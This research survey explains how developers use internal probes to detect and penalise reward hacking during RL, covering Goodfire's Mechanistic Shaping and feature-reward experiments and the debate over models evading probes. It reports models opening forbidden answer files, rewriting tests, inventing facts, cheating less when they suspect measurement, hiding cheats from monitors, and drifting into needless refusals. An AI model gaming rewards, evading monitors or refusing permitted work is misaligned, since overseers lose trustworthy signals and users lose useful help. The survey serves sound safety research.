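In the weakest sense, a model "knows" that it is cheating if its activations contain enough information to tell cheating from honest work. The evidence for this is strong, but it doesn't establish much, because activations reflect the text the model is processing, including the code it has just written. A probe may only be detecting visible features of that code.

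*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which a model of half a billion parameters, trained on arithmetic with a faulty grader, learned to copy a wrong number from the prompt. A probe detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt detected it perfectly, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Just before the model began to write, the probe's AUC was 0.565, close to chance, so there was no sign of an earlier plan to cheat. This was a single run of a tiny model with a very obvious cheat, and the author expected probes to be more useful where no such simple check exists.

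In a stronger sense, a model "knows" it is cheating only if it represents its behaviour as cheating. Goodfire's high-scoring texts support this, because they share an idea rather than a visible form. But the texts describe other people's machines, not the model's own behaviour. If the direction responds to reading about someone else's cheating, a high score during a rollout shows only that the idea is active. The model might be considering a shortcut and rejecting it, or noticing that a test is easy to fool. To show that the signal concerns the model's own conduct, researchers would have to compare rollouts where it cheats with ones where it only discusses cheating, for example when it reviews another model's code.

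A probe can detect cheating accurately even if the model isn't aware of breaking a rule. In the version of Jiang and colleagues' task with read-only tests, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to print the expected outputs, and the probe still reached 0.997. It was presumably detecting a way of writing programs. The labels also determine what a probe learns. When the researchers trained one of their probes only on successful cheats, it tended to rank other attempts to cheat below honest work, with an AUC of 0.303 on the editable tests.

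A model can also represent an action accurately without classing it as cheating. Kezendirane tested the monitors on an unfamiliar trick, in which an agent raised its order completion rate by adding extra orders and completing them. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but flagged none of the 25 cases, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. The small Llama monitor, given one of the prompts, flagged all 25, but each time it wrongly explained that the agent had removed orders. These models were judging another agent's work, but a model that is itself cheating could have the same mismatch between how it represents an action and whether it classes it as cheating, and a correct alarm from a probe would not reveal this.

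Models sometimes write that they are cheating. After 23 failures on a hard problem, GPT-OSS wrote that it "might cheat" by calling `zzz`. In other cases, a model's output leaves out what it knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to translate activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. With this tool they found cases, which they checked using independent methods, where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not write this. The same approach might reveal whether a model represents a rule and its own breach of it, which a single score cannot show. Its translations also need checking, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful explanations.

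In other cases the model may not think it is cheating. *Breaking Bad* includes a business task in which the agent could open and copy a competitor's finished work. The instructions did not clearly forbid this, and Gemma-4-31B's reasoning gave no clear sign that the model considered it wrong. Steering along the going-badly direction had no significant effect on how often the model copied, although it had changed how often the model cheated on the task with contradictory tests. The researchers suggest that the direction drives only deliberate cheating. One ambiguous task is weak evidence for that, but it is a reason not to assume that a model knows it is cheating in every rollout that a benchmark counts as a hack.

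Behaviour provides a more demanding test, because a model that knows it is cheating should be able to stop when it has reason to. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of rollouts on a task with a planted shortcut. Telling the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line may have made Fable 5.2 more cautious in general. But the simplest explanation is that Fable 5.2 could tell which option was the shortcut and took it less often when it had reason to think someone was measuring its conduct.

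## How does Goodfire's November 2026 technique work, and what did it achieve?

After each rollout, Goodfire's November technique measures how strongly the internal signal of cheating appeared and lowers the reward accordingly. In the main experiment, a nine-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary RL went from cheating in about 15% of rollouts to cheating in all of them within ten updates. With the penalty, the model almost stopped cheating and solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly.

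Fel and colleagues submitted their paper on 6 November, the day after Booth's article appeared in TIME. Its date and method fit the study that TIME described. The researchers call their approach Mechanistic Shaping and apply it to four problems: cheating, image classifiers that rely on the wrong clue, chatbots that agree too readily, and harmful answers.

### A game with a forbidden file

For the cheating experiment, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on a version of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model reads the numbers from a file and submits arithmetic expressions. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file, `target.txt`, contains the target itself, and the prompt includes an instruction not to read it.

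Suppose the numbers are 4, 6 and 16, the range is 40 to 60, and the target is 40. A model that peeks at the file can submit 4 × 6 + 16 straight away, while one that obeys has to guess which number to aim for. The prompt doesn't mention that the target is always the lowest number in the range, but an obedient model can learn this.

A model that solves the problem on its nth attempt earns

reward = 0.8 + 0.2/n

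The reward is 1 for solving the problem on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and 0.85 on the fourth. A rollout that never solves it earns 0. Peeking therefore earns more reward at first, because a model that has to guess the target will often need several attempts or fail. Once the model has learned the pattern, it can also earn the full reward without peeking.

The researchers track the peek rate, the share of rollouts that open the forbidden file, and the honest solve rate, the share that solve the problem without opening it. Solving the problem by using the pattern in the targets counts as honest because it breaks no instruction, though it is arguably also a shortcut.

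### How the penalty works

The technique changes the reward that RL uses to update the model. It leaves the problems, prompts and grader unchanged, and it doesn't steer the model during a rollout.

Before training, the researchers need a direction for cheating, and they tried two ways of finding one. The first was to train a probe to distinguish forbidden from permitted tool calls, using the original model's activations at the moment it called a tool in its own Countdown rollouts. The second was to compute a difference in means from the synthetic examples in Goodfire's September study, which are correct and cheating solutions to ordinary software tasks unrelated to Countdown.

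Each training update then has five steps:

1. The model makes 32 attempts at the same problem, and the grader gives each one a reward, r.
2. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt, the program measures how far the activations at layer 19 extend along the direction. It keeps the highest value, M.
3. It compares each attempt's M with the rest of the group to get a relative score, s.
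4. It subtracts a multiple of s from the reward.
5. GRPO computes the advantages from the new rewards and updates the model.

In symbols, where "spread" means the standard deviation:

s = (M − group mean of M) / group spread of M

new reward = r − λ × s

λ = 0.4 × min(1, spread of rewards in this group / spread of rewards at the start of training)

The earlier GRPO example, with one honest solution, one successful cheat and six failures, shows the effect. If the cheat has an M of 9 and the other seven attempts each have an M of 1, the mean is 2 and the spread is 2.65. That makes s +2.65 for the cheat and −0.38 for each other attempt. If the rewards are as spread out as they were at the start, λ is 0.4.

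| Attempt | Reward | New reward | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 1.15 | +0.75 | +0.90 |
| Cheat | 1 | −0.06 | +0.75 | −0.31 |
| Each failure | 0 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

The grader still gives the cheat full marks, but training now makes cheating less likely. It discourages the cheat about three times as strongly as it discourages a failure, and it reinforces the honest solution more than before.

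This depends on how well the signal separates cheating from other behaviour. Because the program keeps only the highest value, a single moment can determine the score for a whole rollout. Suppose the honest attempt also has an M of 9, because the model considered opening the file and decided against it. The honest solution and the cheat then both get an advantage of +0.06, and each failure gets −0.02, so training would slightly reinforce the honest solution and the cheat equally. A direction that responds to the idea of cheating, as Goodfire's September direction may, could have this effect on some rollouts.

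The formula for λ also weakens the penalty when the attempts in a group earn similar rewards, so that the penalty doesn't outweigh small differences in how well the model did the task. If all the rewards are equal, λ is zero, so there is no penalty when the model cheats in every attempt and succeeds at the first try each time. The technique therefore has to start before cheating becomes widespread, as it did on Countdown, where the model initially peeked in only about 15% of rollouts.

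#### Where the score comes from

Fel and colleagues compared three ways of computing the score. In the simplest, the program reads the activations of the model it is training and treats the score as a fixed number. Training can then lower the penalty only by making high-scoring text less likely.

In another version, training also adjusts the model's activations directly to lower the score. This reduces the penalty more precisely, but the model can then lower the score by representing the same behaviour differently.

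The last version requires extra computation because it uses a separate, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, which stays unchanged during training. The larger model processes the smaller model's rollouts, and the program measures a cheating direction in the larger model's activations. Goodfire had already used rewards of this kind to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT by 58%, at about one-ninetieth of the cost per intervention of a language-model judge.

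The separate model has no access to the trained model's internal computations. It works more like the text monitors discussed earlier, except that the program reads the separate model's activations rather than a written verdict. This version would miss a plan to cheat that left no trace in the trained model's text.

### What happened to the cheating

Under ordinary GRPO, the peek rate reached 100% within ten updates and the honest solve rate fell to zero. The same happened when the researchers computed the penalty from a random direction, so the choice of direction clearly mattered. This control is useful because a random direction had reduced cheating in one of the steering experiments in *Breaking Bad*.

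All three versions of the penalty suppressed peeking within about ten updates. By the end of training, each version's honest solve rate, averaged over three runs, was between 96% and 98%. A rollout that peeks can't count as an honest solve, so the average peek rate was at most 4%. Performance fell very little, since the model still answered almost every problem correctly.

Fel and colleagues also tried filtering, which discards every rollout that opens the forbidden file before GRPO compares the rest. This prevented cheating in only one of three runs, possibly because training neither reinforces nor discourages a cheat that has been discarded. In the group of eight, discarding the cheat leaves one success and six failures, with advantages of +0.86 and −0.14, and the cheat has no influence on the update.

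Filtering used perfect information about which rollouts had peeked, yet the internal penalty did better. However, filtering discards cheats while the penalty punishes them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the internal signal's contribution. Researchers could measure that contribution by comparing the internal penalty with a plain deduction for opening `target.txt`. That deduction would be easy to apply on Countdown, since a simple program can detect which files the model opened. The internal signal would be more valuable for cheats that leave no such record, such as reciting a solution from memory.

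In the version where training could adjust the activations directly, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted calls) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the other two versions, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly fitted probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in all three, so the activations still contained the information needed to tell forbidden calls from permitted ones, even where the original probe no longer detected it.

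### From Countdown to chess

The researchers then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles without further training. Each puzzle came with a forbidden file, `best_move.txt`, that contained the solution.

| Model | Opened the forbidden file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before any Countdown training | 30% | 26% |
| After ordinary GRPO | 99% | 1% |
| After penalty from its own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
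| After penalty from the separate model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

A rate of 0.4% is about two puzzles in 512. Ordinary GRPO had made cheating worse on a game the model never practised, which supports the worry that reward hacking spreads beyond the tasks where a model learns it. The penalty's effect also spread beyond the tasks used in training.

The increase in honest solving is larger than the drop in peeking can explain. Before training, the model left the file closed in 70% of episodes and solved the puzzle without opening it in 26%, so it succeeded in about 37% of the episodes where it didn't peek. If the penalty had only stopped the peeking, the honest solve rate after training would probably have been near 37%, but it was between 48% and 71%. Practice on Countdown may also have taught the model to work better with files and tools, or to keep trying after a wrong answer.

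The best result came from the version that doesn't use the trained model's activations, so the technique can work without them, at least when the cheating is visible in the rollout. The separate model is nearly four times the size of the trained one, so its better signal may come from its greater ability.

The chess experiment uses a new task but the same kind of cheating, which is opening a file that contains the answer after being told not to. It can't show whether the trained model would also avoid rewriting a test, copying a bug fix from a project's history or misleading a grader. There is some evidence that the signal covers more than one trick, because the direction built from cheating on software tasks also suppressed peeking on Countdown. But the model might have learned only to leave forbidden files alone. A test with several kinds of cheating, some of them absent from both the training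 tasks and the examples used to build the direction, would show whether it learned more than that.

The prohibition was also explicit in both games. In real work, instructions often don't mention a particular shortcut, and if a model doesn't recognise it as cheating, the penalty may have no signal to act on.

### When honest work cannot win

Countdown is a favourable test because honest work can eventually earn as much reward as cheating, so the penalty only has to guide training towards one of two equally rewarding solutions. The tasks behind the Hugging Face break-in were harder in this respect, because agents were most active on problems that no model had ever solved, where an honest attempt had little chance of earning any reward.

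The penalty formula gives some idea of what would happen on an impossible task. Assume that every successful cheat earns 1, every honest attempt fails and earns 0, and the signal separates the two perfectly. Let p be the share of attempts that cheat, and let λ take its maximum value of 0.4. The difference between the new reward for a cheat and the new reward for a failure is then

difference = 1 − 0.4 / √(p(1 − p))

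Training favours cheating when this is positive.

| Cheats among 32 attempts | New reward for a cheat | New reward for a failure | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.55 | 0.10 | honest failure |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.23 | cheating |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.40 | cheating |

The penalty is strong enough while cheating is rare, because a few cheats stand out from the group. Once more than a fifth of the attempts are cheats, each one stands out less, and training favors cheating over honest failure until the share passes four-fifths. At the 15% peek rate where Countdown started, the difference would be −0.12, so training would favor honest failure only slightly. A noisier signal could reverse that.

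Under the same assumptions, raising the penalty weight from 0.4 to anything above 0.5 would solve this part of the problem by making honest failure more rewarding than cheating at every share. But a stronger penalty also increases the effect of the signal's mistakes, including flagging honest attempts in which the model only considered cheating. On real tasks, developers would have to find a weight that deters cheating without discouraging legitimate work, and Countdown offers little guidance because the honest route was so good there.

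Baum's analysis of safety rules raises the same concern. On Countdown, the gain from breaking the rule shrinks towards zero as the model learns the pattern in the targets, but on an impossible task the gain stays large however long training lasts.

### Penalising what a model relies on

Mechanistic Shaping has two halves. The first, which Fel and colleagues call expression shaping, subtracts an internal score from the reward to discourage a model from producing behaviour that contains a certain concept. The second, reliance shaping, discourages a model from using a concept to make a decision. In the researchers' example, a model that screens job applications should not base a candidate's score on gender, even if it can tell the gender from the résumé.

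Reliance shaping adds a penalty directly to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × ν²

One measure of reliance, ν, is how much the model's output changes per unit that its activations move along the concept's direction, multiplied by how far the activations currently extend along it. If the output rises by 0.5 per unit and the activations extend 4 units, ν is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. Training can reduce the penalty by making the output less sensitive to the concept or by making the model represent the concept less strongly. A weaker representation may be undesirable if someone wants to monitor the concept later.

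The researchers tested this on pictures of birds. In the 2,066 training pictures, land birds always appeared on land and waterbirds always on water, so a classifier could get every training label right from the background alone. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier did worst. Several versions of reliance shaping raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. The researchers found the background's direction using only 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

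The researchers ran a similar test on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. After ordinary training on X-rays where the two always occurred together, accuracy in the worst-performing group of patients was 33.3%. Training on balanced data raised it to 56%. Some versions of reliance shaping matched or exceeded that figure using clues that Claude Opus 5.5 had flagged as suspicious, without labels showing which X-rays contained drains. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one extra correct answer in a single run changes the group's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

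These experiments concern shortcuts in classification, where the model is not working around an instruction, but they show that a direction can supply information missing from the training labels. Training lacks similar information when the grader can't tell a cheat from an honest solution.

#### Where penalising individual answers failed

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, was harder to prevent. Fel and colleagues measured it by asking a model a factual question, telling it that its answer was wrong, and counting how often it changed the answer. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely.

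When a language model searched those pairs for sycophancy, it flagged fewer than 1%, and more of the flagged replies were rejected than preferred. OLMo's sycophancy probably came from how the developers had made the pairs. The preferred replies mostly came from a large model, and the rejected ones from a much smaller, far less sycophantic model. OLMo may have learned the general difference between the two models, even though few individual replies showed it.

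Penalising individual replies with an internal score reduced sycophancy only by losing some of DPO's benefits, much as slower training would. Data filtering and inoculation prompting had the same drawback. Reliance shaping kept sycophancy close to its original level while preserving nearly all of DPO's benefits, and it also worked on models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters.

This result is relevant to cheating because the Countdown penalty is also applied to individual attempts. That penalty worked because the cheat was a distinct action that the signal could detect. If a model learns a general willingness to cut corners from many attempts that each look acceptable, the same penalty may have nothing to detect. Reliance shaping might then work better, but the researchers did not use it in their cheating experiment.

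### Side effects and longer training

In the experiment on harmful requests, Fel and colleagues made the internal score the entire reward, whereas on Countdown the model still had to solve the problem to earn a reward. For harmful requests, a separate training term kept the model close to a reference model.

They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct altered to stop refusing requests. When a frozen copy of the original model supplied the scores, harmfulness on the JailbreakBench test fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 for both models. An earlier method that trains directly through a probe reduced it to 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama.

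The models also became too cautious. On one set of safe prompts, the share that Mistral answered fell from 98% to 80% with training, and Llama's share fell from 98% to 86%. The researchers had considered only versions that answered at least 80% of that set, so the chosen Mistral model just met their minimum. On safe prompts they had not used to choose a version, Mistral's rate fell from 91% to 67%. They ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

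With much longer training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals. These scored well because they contained little that the direction registered as harmful. This was reward hacking again, since the model satisfied the new grader without being useful. A reward for completing the task offers some protection. On Countdown, for example, a model that only lectured the user would never reach the target and would earn little reward.

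That protection is weaker when the task's own grader is easy to fool. A model might then learn to do poor work that passes the tests and avoids the cheating direction. Countdown had one known cheat, and the researchers could count exactly how often it occurred. With a larger set of tasks, they would need to look separately for new cheats that neither the grader nor the direction detects.

Fel and colleagues leave open how the technique behaves in longer training runs and in models as large as the leading developers' models. The largest language model they trained had 32 billion parameters, and they used it only in the sycophancy experiment. The evidence on cheating comes from one nine-billion-parameter model that learned a single game. Fel and colleagues also warn that longer training can make the original probe less reliable, even when the model that supplies the score never changes.

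## Can a model be trained on its own internal signals without learning to hide them?

A penalty based on an internal signal shrinks if the model stops cheating, but also if it keeps cheating in a way the signal no longer picks up. Critics call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" because the behaviour may persist after the detector stops catching it. Goodfire has defended its own version since February 2026, and much of the argument is about which model's activations the probe reads.

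### Intentional design

Goodfire calls its programme intentional design. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Tom McGrath describes ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards, and try again. McGrath wants to use interpretability tools to see what a model is learning from each example and change that during training.

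McGrath gives the example of a text that does simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Each training step computes a gradient, which specifies how every parameter should change to fit the example better. Goodfire breaks the gradient into parts that match labelled directions in the model's activations. Some parts concern arithmetic, some concern pirate speech, and others concern incidental features of the text, such as encouraging language. A developer could then keep the arithmetic parts and leave out the pirate speech.

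Deleting the pirate part of each gradient doesn't work, because the training texts still favour pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. McGrath's rule is therefore to avoid fighting gradient descent, the procedure that makes these changes. Goodfire reports that other algorithms do allow a developer to choose what the model learns. Longterm Wiki summarises an online discussion in which commenters doubted this, arguing that nobody can interpret every part of a gradient, so training could push unwanted behaviour into the parts nobody understands.

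### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire's first demonstration changes the reward rather than the gradient. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google.

The researchers first had Gemma answer questions from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers in fields such as biography, law and medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search, marked each claim as supported or hallucinated and judged Gemma's attempts to repair the false claims. The researchers then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

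With the probes in place, training works as follows:

1. One probe finds each checkable claim in an answer, and another estimates whether the claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model looks at it again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable reply.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma, which training never changes, reads the reply. One probe on the copy's activations scores retractions, and another scores corrections.
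4. The program multiplies the probe's score by two more scores, for legibility and for staying on topic, which the original Gemma gives by reading the text.
5. RL uses the product as the reward and updates the model in training.

Multiplying the scores offers some protection against nonsense. If a garbled correction scored 0.9 on the probe but 0.1 for legibility, its combined score would be at most 0.09.

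#### What the 58% includes

On 999 prompts held back for testing, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Training was only part of that system, which keeps running the probes afterward. For every flagged claim, it generates 32 possible repairs, uses the probes to help choose one, and inserts it into the answer while the model is still writing.

Prasad and colleagues break down the reduction by cause. Of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with. Another 35 disappear because the inserted repairs make the rest of the answer more accurate, for example by stopping later sentences from building on an early mistake. The system corrects or retracts another 13. Running the trained model without the probes would therefore reduce hallucinations by only 10%.

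The system achieved a 31% reduction without inserting repairs into the answer. The original Gemma achieved about the same reduction with the probes and inserted repairs but no RL. About half of the headline reduction can therefore be achieved without training the model on its internal signals.

The system also left many errors in place. Its monitor caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those the monitor caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

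The evidence that the method saves money is stronger. The researchers spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. This comparison covers only the rewards and leaves out the cost of Gemini's original labels.

Checks for side effects found little harm. Across ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The average number of checkable claims per answer hardly changed, from 63.6 to 63.4, so the model did not hallucinate less simply by claiming less. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. When the system inserted repairs, the average number of claims fell to 59.1, and in rare cases repeated repairs made the answer break down.

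Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also counted the hallucinations at the end, so any mistake the probes learned from Gemini would probably also appear in the final count. The researchers audited the labels by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Goodfire's work on Ai2's open Olmo models uses internal signals before training begins. Ai2 publishes the data, the training recipes and intermediate versions of the models. The data include Dolci, a collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply.

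Before preference training, Goodfire's tool compares how strongly the preferred and rejected replies activate particular features in the model. If the preferred replies consistently activate a feature more strongly, training will probably reinforce it. Goodfire divides the difference by its standard deviation to measure its size, and checks that it has the same direction in both halves of the dataset.

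In September 2026 Ai2 reported that preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but had also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual preference pairs in which the preferred reply encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire reports that training on a corrected dataset improved safety and performance.

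The tool also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a change nobody had thought to test for. A cheating probe needs examples of cheating, but the tool found this change without anyone defining the behaviour in advance.

The size of the effect is clearer in an earlier experiment on OLMo 2 7B, where Goodfire used a probe to find the preference pairs behind one kind of harmful compliance. Retraining without those pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and retraining with their preferred and rejected labels swapped reduced it by 78%. The second result suggests that many of the pairs were mislabelled.

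The critics' objection applies much less to editing data in this way than to RLFR. The replies already exist, so the model in training can't change them to suit the probe. In RL, the model produces its own training material, and any change that improves the probe's score can earn a reward. But editing works only if the fault is visible in particular examples. In Fel and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, few individual replies were visibly sycophantic, and filtering them out reduced some of the benefits of training.

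### How a model could escape the probe

If training lowers a model's reward each time a probe flags cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may learn to evade the probe. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, describe two kinds of evasion. In semantic evasion, the model learns to cheat in ways the probe never recognised. In representation evasion, its activations shift until the same cheat no longer triggers the probe. The penalty decreases in all three cases, so the reward alone can't show which change occurred.

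Critics worry most about representation evasion. Other tools that read the same activations may fail along with the probe, and the model's text may show no sign of the problem. A low probe score is some evidence that a model isn't cheating before such training, but afterwards it may only mean that the training lowered the score. The developer could then release a model that still cheats, having lost one of the few ways to detect the cheating.

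Wong and colleagues observed both kinds of evasion. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming puzzles that it could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe flagged an answer, but most runs still ended in cheating.

The researchers separated the two kinds of evasion by running the same answers through the original model and comparing the probe's scores. If the probe detects a cheat in the original model's activations but not in the trained model's, the trained model's representation has shifted. Qwen first learned to write cheats that the probe missed in both models. Once cheating was common, Qwen's activations also shifted, which lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

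This happened even though the penalty was an ordinary reward. Training never adjusted the activations directly to lower the probe's score, although earlier research had suggested that such a shift required direct adjustment. Discarding the flagged answers without penalising them prevented the shift, but the model could still learn cheats that the probe missed.

### What the frozen copy blocks

In RLFR, the probe reads the frozen copy's activations, so the trained model can affect its score only through the text it writes. If the trained model began to represent false claims differently, its reward would change only if its text also changed. The frozen copy therefore removes the direct incentive for representation evasion.

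Semantic evasion remains possible because a frozen copy, like any imperfect grader, can be misled. It has fixed weaknesses, such as accepting a certain style of correction even when the facts are wrong. The model in training produces a huge number of replies, and RL reinforces whichever ones score well. Zvi Mowshowitz and other critics therefore think enough optimisation pressure could teach a model to write text that misleads the copy.

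An experiment by Wong and colleagues supports the concern about fixed weaknesses. They simulated monitors that made random mistakes. One that was right only 70% of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as the real probe, even though the probe had been no less accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a mistake that the probe makes every time, but not a random one.

Wong and colleagues also tested hallucination and got much worse results than Goodfire. They rewarded Qwen for writing detailed, accurate, good-quality biographies, and it learned to raise its total score by inventing facts. A simple probe penalty did not reduce the problem, and an improved method reduced it by only 9 percentage points. The probe had detected 68% of hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during RL. Because the probe read the trained model's activations,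 either kind of evasion could have contributed to the lower detection rate, as could the unfamiliar material.

The rewards probably explain part of the difference. Wong and colleagues rewarded detail, so an invented fact could raise the model's score if the probe missed it. Prasad and colleagues rewarded good repairs, so the model could easily earn a high score by honestly retracting a claim instead of misleading the probe.

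*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes the general conditions under which a model benefits from hiding its cheating. A penalty replaces open cheating with hidden cheating if hiding lowers the model's net reward by less than the penalty would, and hidden cheating still earns more than honest work. Suppose passing a task earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.6, and hiding a cheat lowers the net reward by 0.2 because it takes extra effort or sometimes fails. Suppose also that the detector catches every open cheat and no hidden ones.

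| Approach | Task the model can solve 90% of the time | Task it can solve 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Open cheating | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The penalty makes honesty the best choice on the easier task, but hidden cheating the best choice on the harder one. Without a penalty, open cheating would have been the best choice on the harder task. Hochberg finds that on unsolvable tasks, if cheating and hiding it take little effort, only near-certain detection deters concealment.

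### Goodfire's replies

Goodfire's McGrath agrees with critics that training a model directly through a probe, in the simplest way, teaches it to fool the probe. But he claims that modest changes to the method prevent this, and that critics who reject the whole idea could rule out useful solutions before anyone has tested them.

The main evidence is that Goodfire's probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations to choose among 32 repairs, the system corrected and retracted about as many hallucinations as it did with the frozen copy's activations. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post that accompanied the paper, concludes that the model could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations. Goodfire also reports that the approach kept working over billions of tokens of RL.

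This is good evidence against representation evasion, although the comparison comes from a single training run. It is weaker evidence against semantic evasion, because text that misleads the frozen copy would probably also mislead the same probe on a trained model with similar activations. The evidence against semantic evasion is that Gemini, using web search, counted fewer false claims from the trained model. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimisation might change the result.

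Fel and colleagues saw a drift into moralising and refusals when they trained for longer against a frozen scorer. The activations changed less. The average size of Llama's activations stayed within 3% of the original, whereas training directly through a probe had made activations grow. However, Mistral's last layers became harder to monitor even with the frozen scorer. Fel and colleagues conclude that developers must check a model's behaviour and the reliability of its internal signals separately.

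To make up for the loss of an independent check, McGrath proposes using different tools for training and testing. The training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly. Before release, developers could use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length. This would help if the testing tools still flagged a model that had evaded the training tools. But McGrath notes that the most successful current tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they may share weaknesses. Wong and colleagues found a similar problem when they used a language model as the monitor. Three other language models that had played no part in the training also became much worse at recognising the cheats.

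According to the host's summary of their interview on The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and Balsam agree that these techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be applied to the most advanced models yet. But they argue that AI is advancing too quickly for researchers to leave any promising route to control unexplored.

### An experiment that could settle it

Goodfire and its critics disagree mainly about what happens under more optimisation pressure. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model against the same frozen probe for ten times as long as Goodfire did. The task would reward misbehaviour in half the runs, as Wong and colleagues' biography task did, but not in the other half. The researchers would also train a comparison group without the probe.

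At regular intervals, the researchers would measure actual misbehaviour using people or tools that had no part in building the probe. They would also run the original probe on two sets of activations for the same text, one from the frozen copy and one from the trained model. The results would distinguish the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Actual misbehaviour | Probe score on the frozen copy | Probe score on the trained model |
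|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves better | falls | falls | falls |
| Semantic evasion | stays high | falls | falls |
| Representation evasion | stays high | stays high | falls |

Goodfire's view implies that the first row should hold even after long training. The critics expect the second row to appear eventually, and if Hochberg is right, it would probably appear soonest where misbehaviour is rewarded and honest work rarely succeeds. If the model kept behaving better under those conditions, that would be strong evidence for Goodfire. Hochberg's analysis of 266 published training runs shows why all three measurements matter. Rescoring the text on frozen representations exposed some problems that low scores on the trained models had hidden, but other failures could be found only by checking the behaviour itself.

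The researchers would also need to distinguish a probe that has lost the signal from one that needs a new threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when RL teaches a model to bluff, took a probe from the original model that estimated whether an answer was derivable and applied it to later versions. In ten runs where honesty collapsed, the average score for underivable problems had moved to the "derivable" side of the old threshold. But the probe still reliably ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. Fitting a new probe to the trained model would further test whether the information was still there.

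### How far this applies to the November technique

Booth's summary doesn't mention internal signals. If the study is Fel and colleagues' paper, though, the whole debate applies to it.

Of the three versions tested on Countdown, only the one with a separate, larger model has the protection of a frozen reader. A larger reader is probably harder to mislead than a frozen copy of the same size, so using one is a possible answer to the critics. The advantage would shrink for the most capable models, because no developer has a much stronger model to read their work.

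The version that adjusts activations directly is closest to what critics call forbidden. As they predicted, the penalty made the original probe almost useless for checking the model, but contrary to their prediction, it also stopped the cheating.

The simplest version of the technique uses an ordinary penalty based on the trained model's own activations. It worked on Countdown, although a similar method failed for Wong and colleagues. One likely reason is that on Countdown, honest solutions could earn as much reward as cheating, whereas Qwen3-4B solved only about 20% of Wong and colleagues' hard puzzles before training. When they added easier puzzles, 60% of the runs without a monitor ended in cheating, compared with all of them on the hard set.

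The cheats also differ in how easily a model can disguise them. Opening a forbidden file is hard to hide, but a model that rewrites a test can add comments that make the change look like a legitimate repair. Fel and colleagues' penalty has not yet been tested on a cheat like that with problems the model can rarely solve honestly, where the model would gain most from evasion.

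## How do other ways of training against cheating compare?

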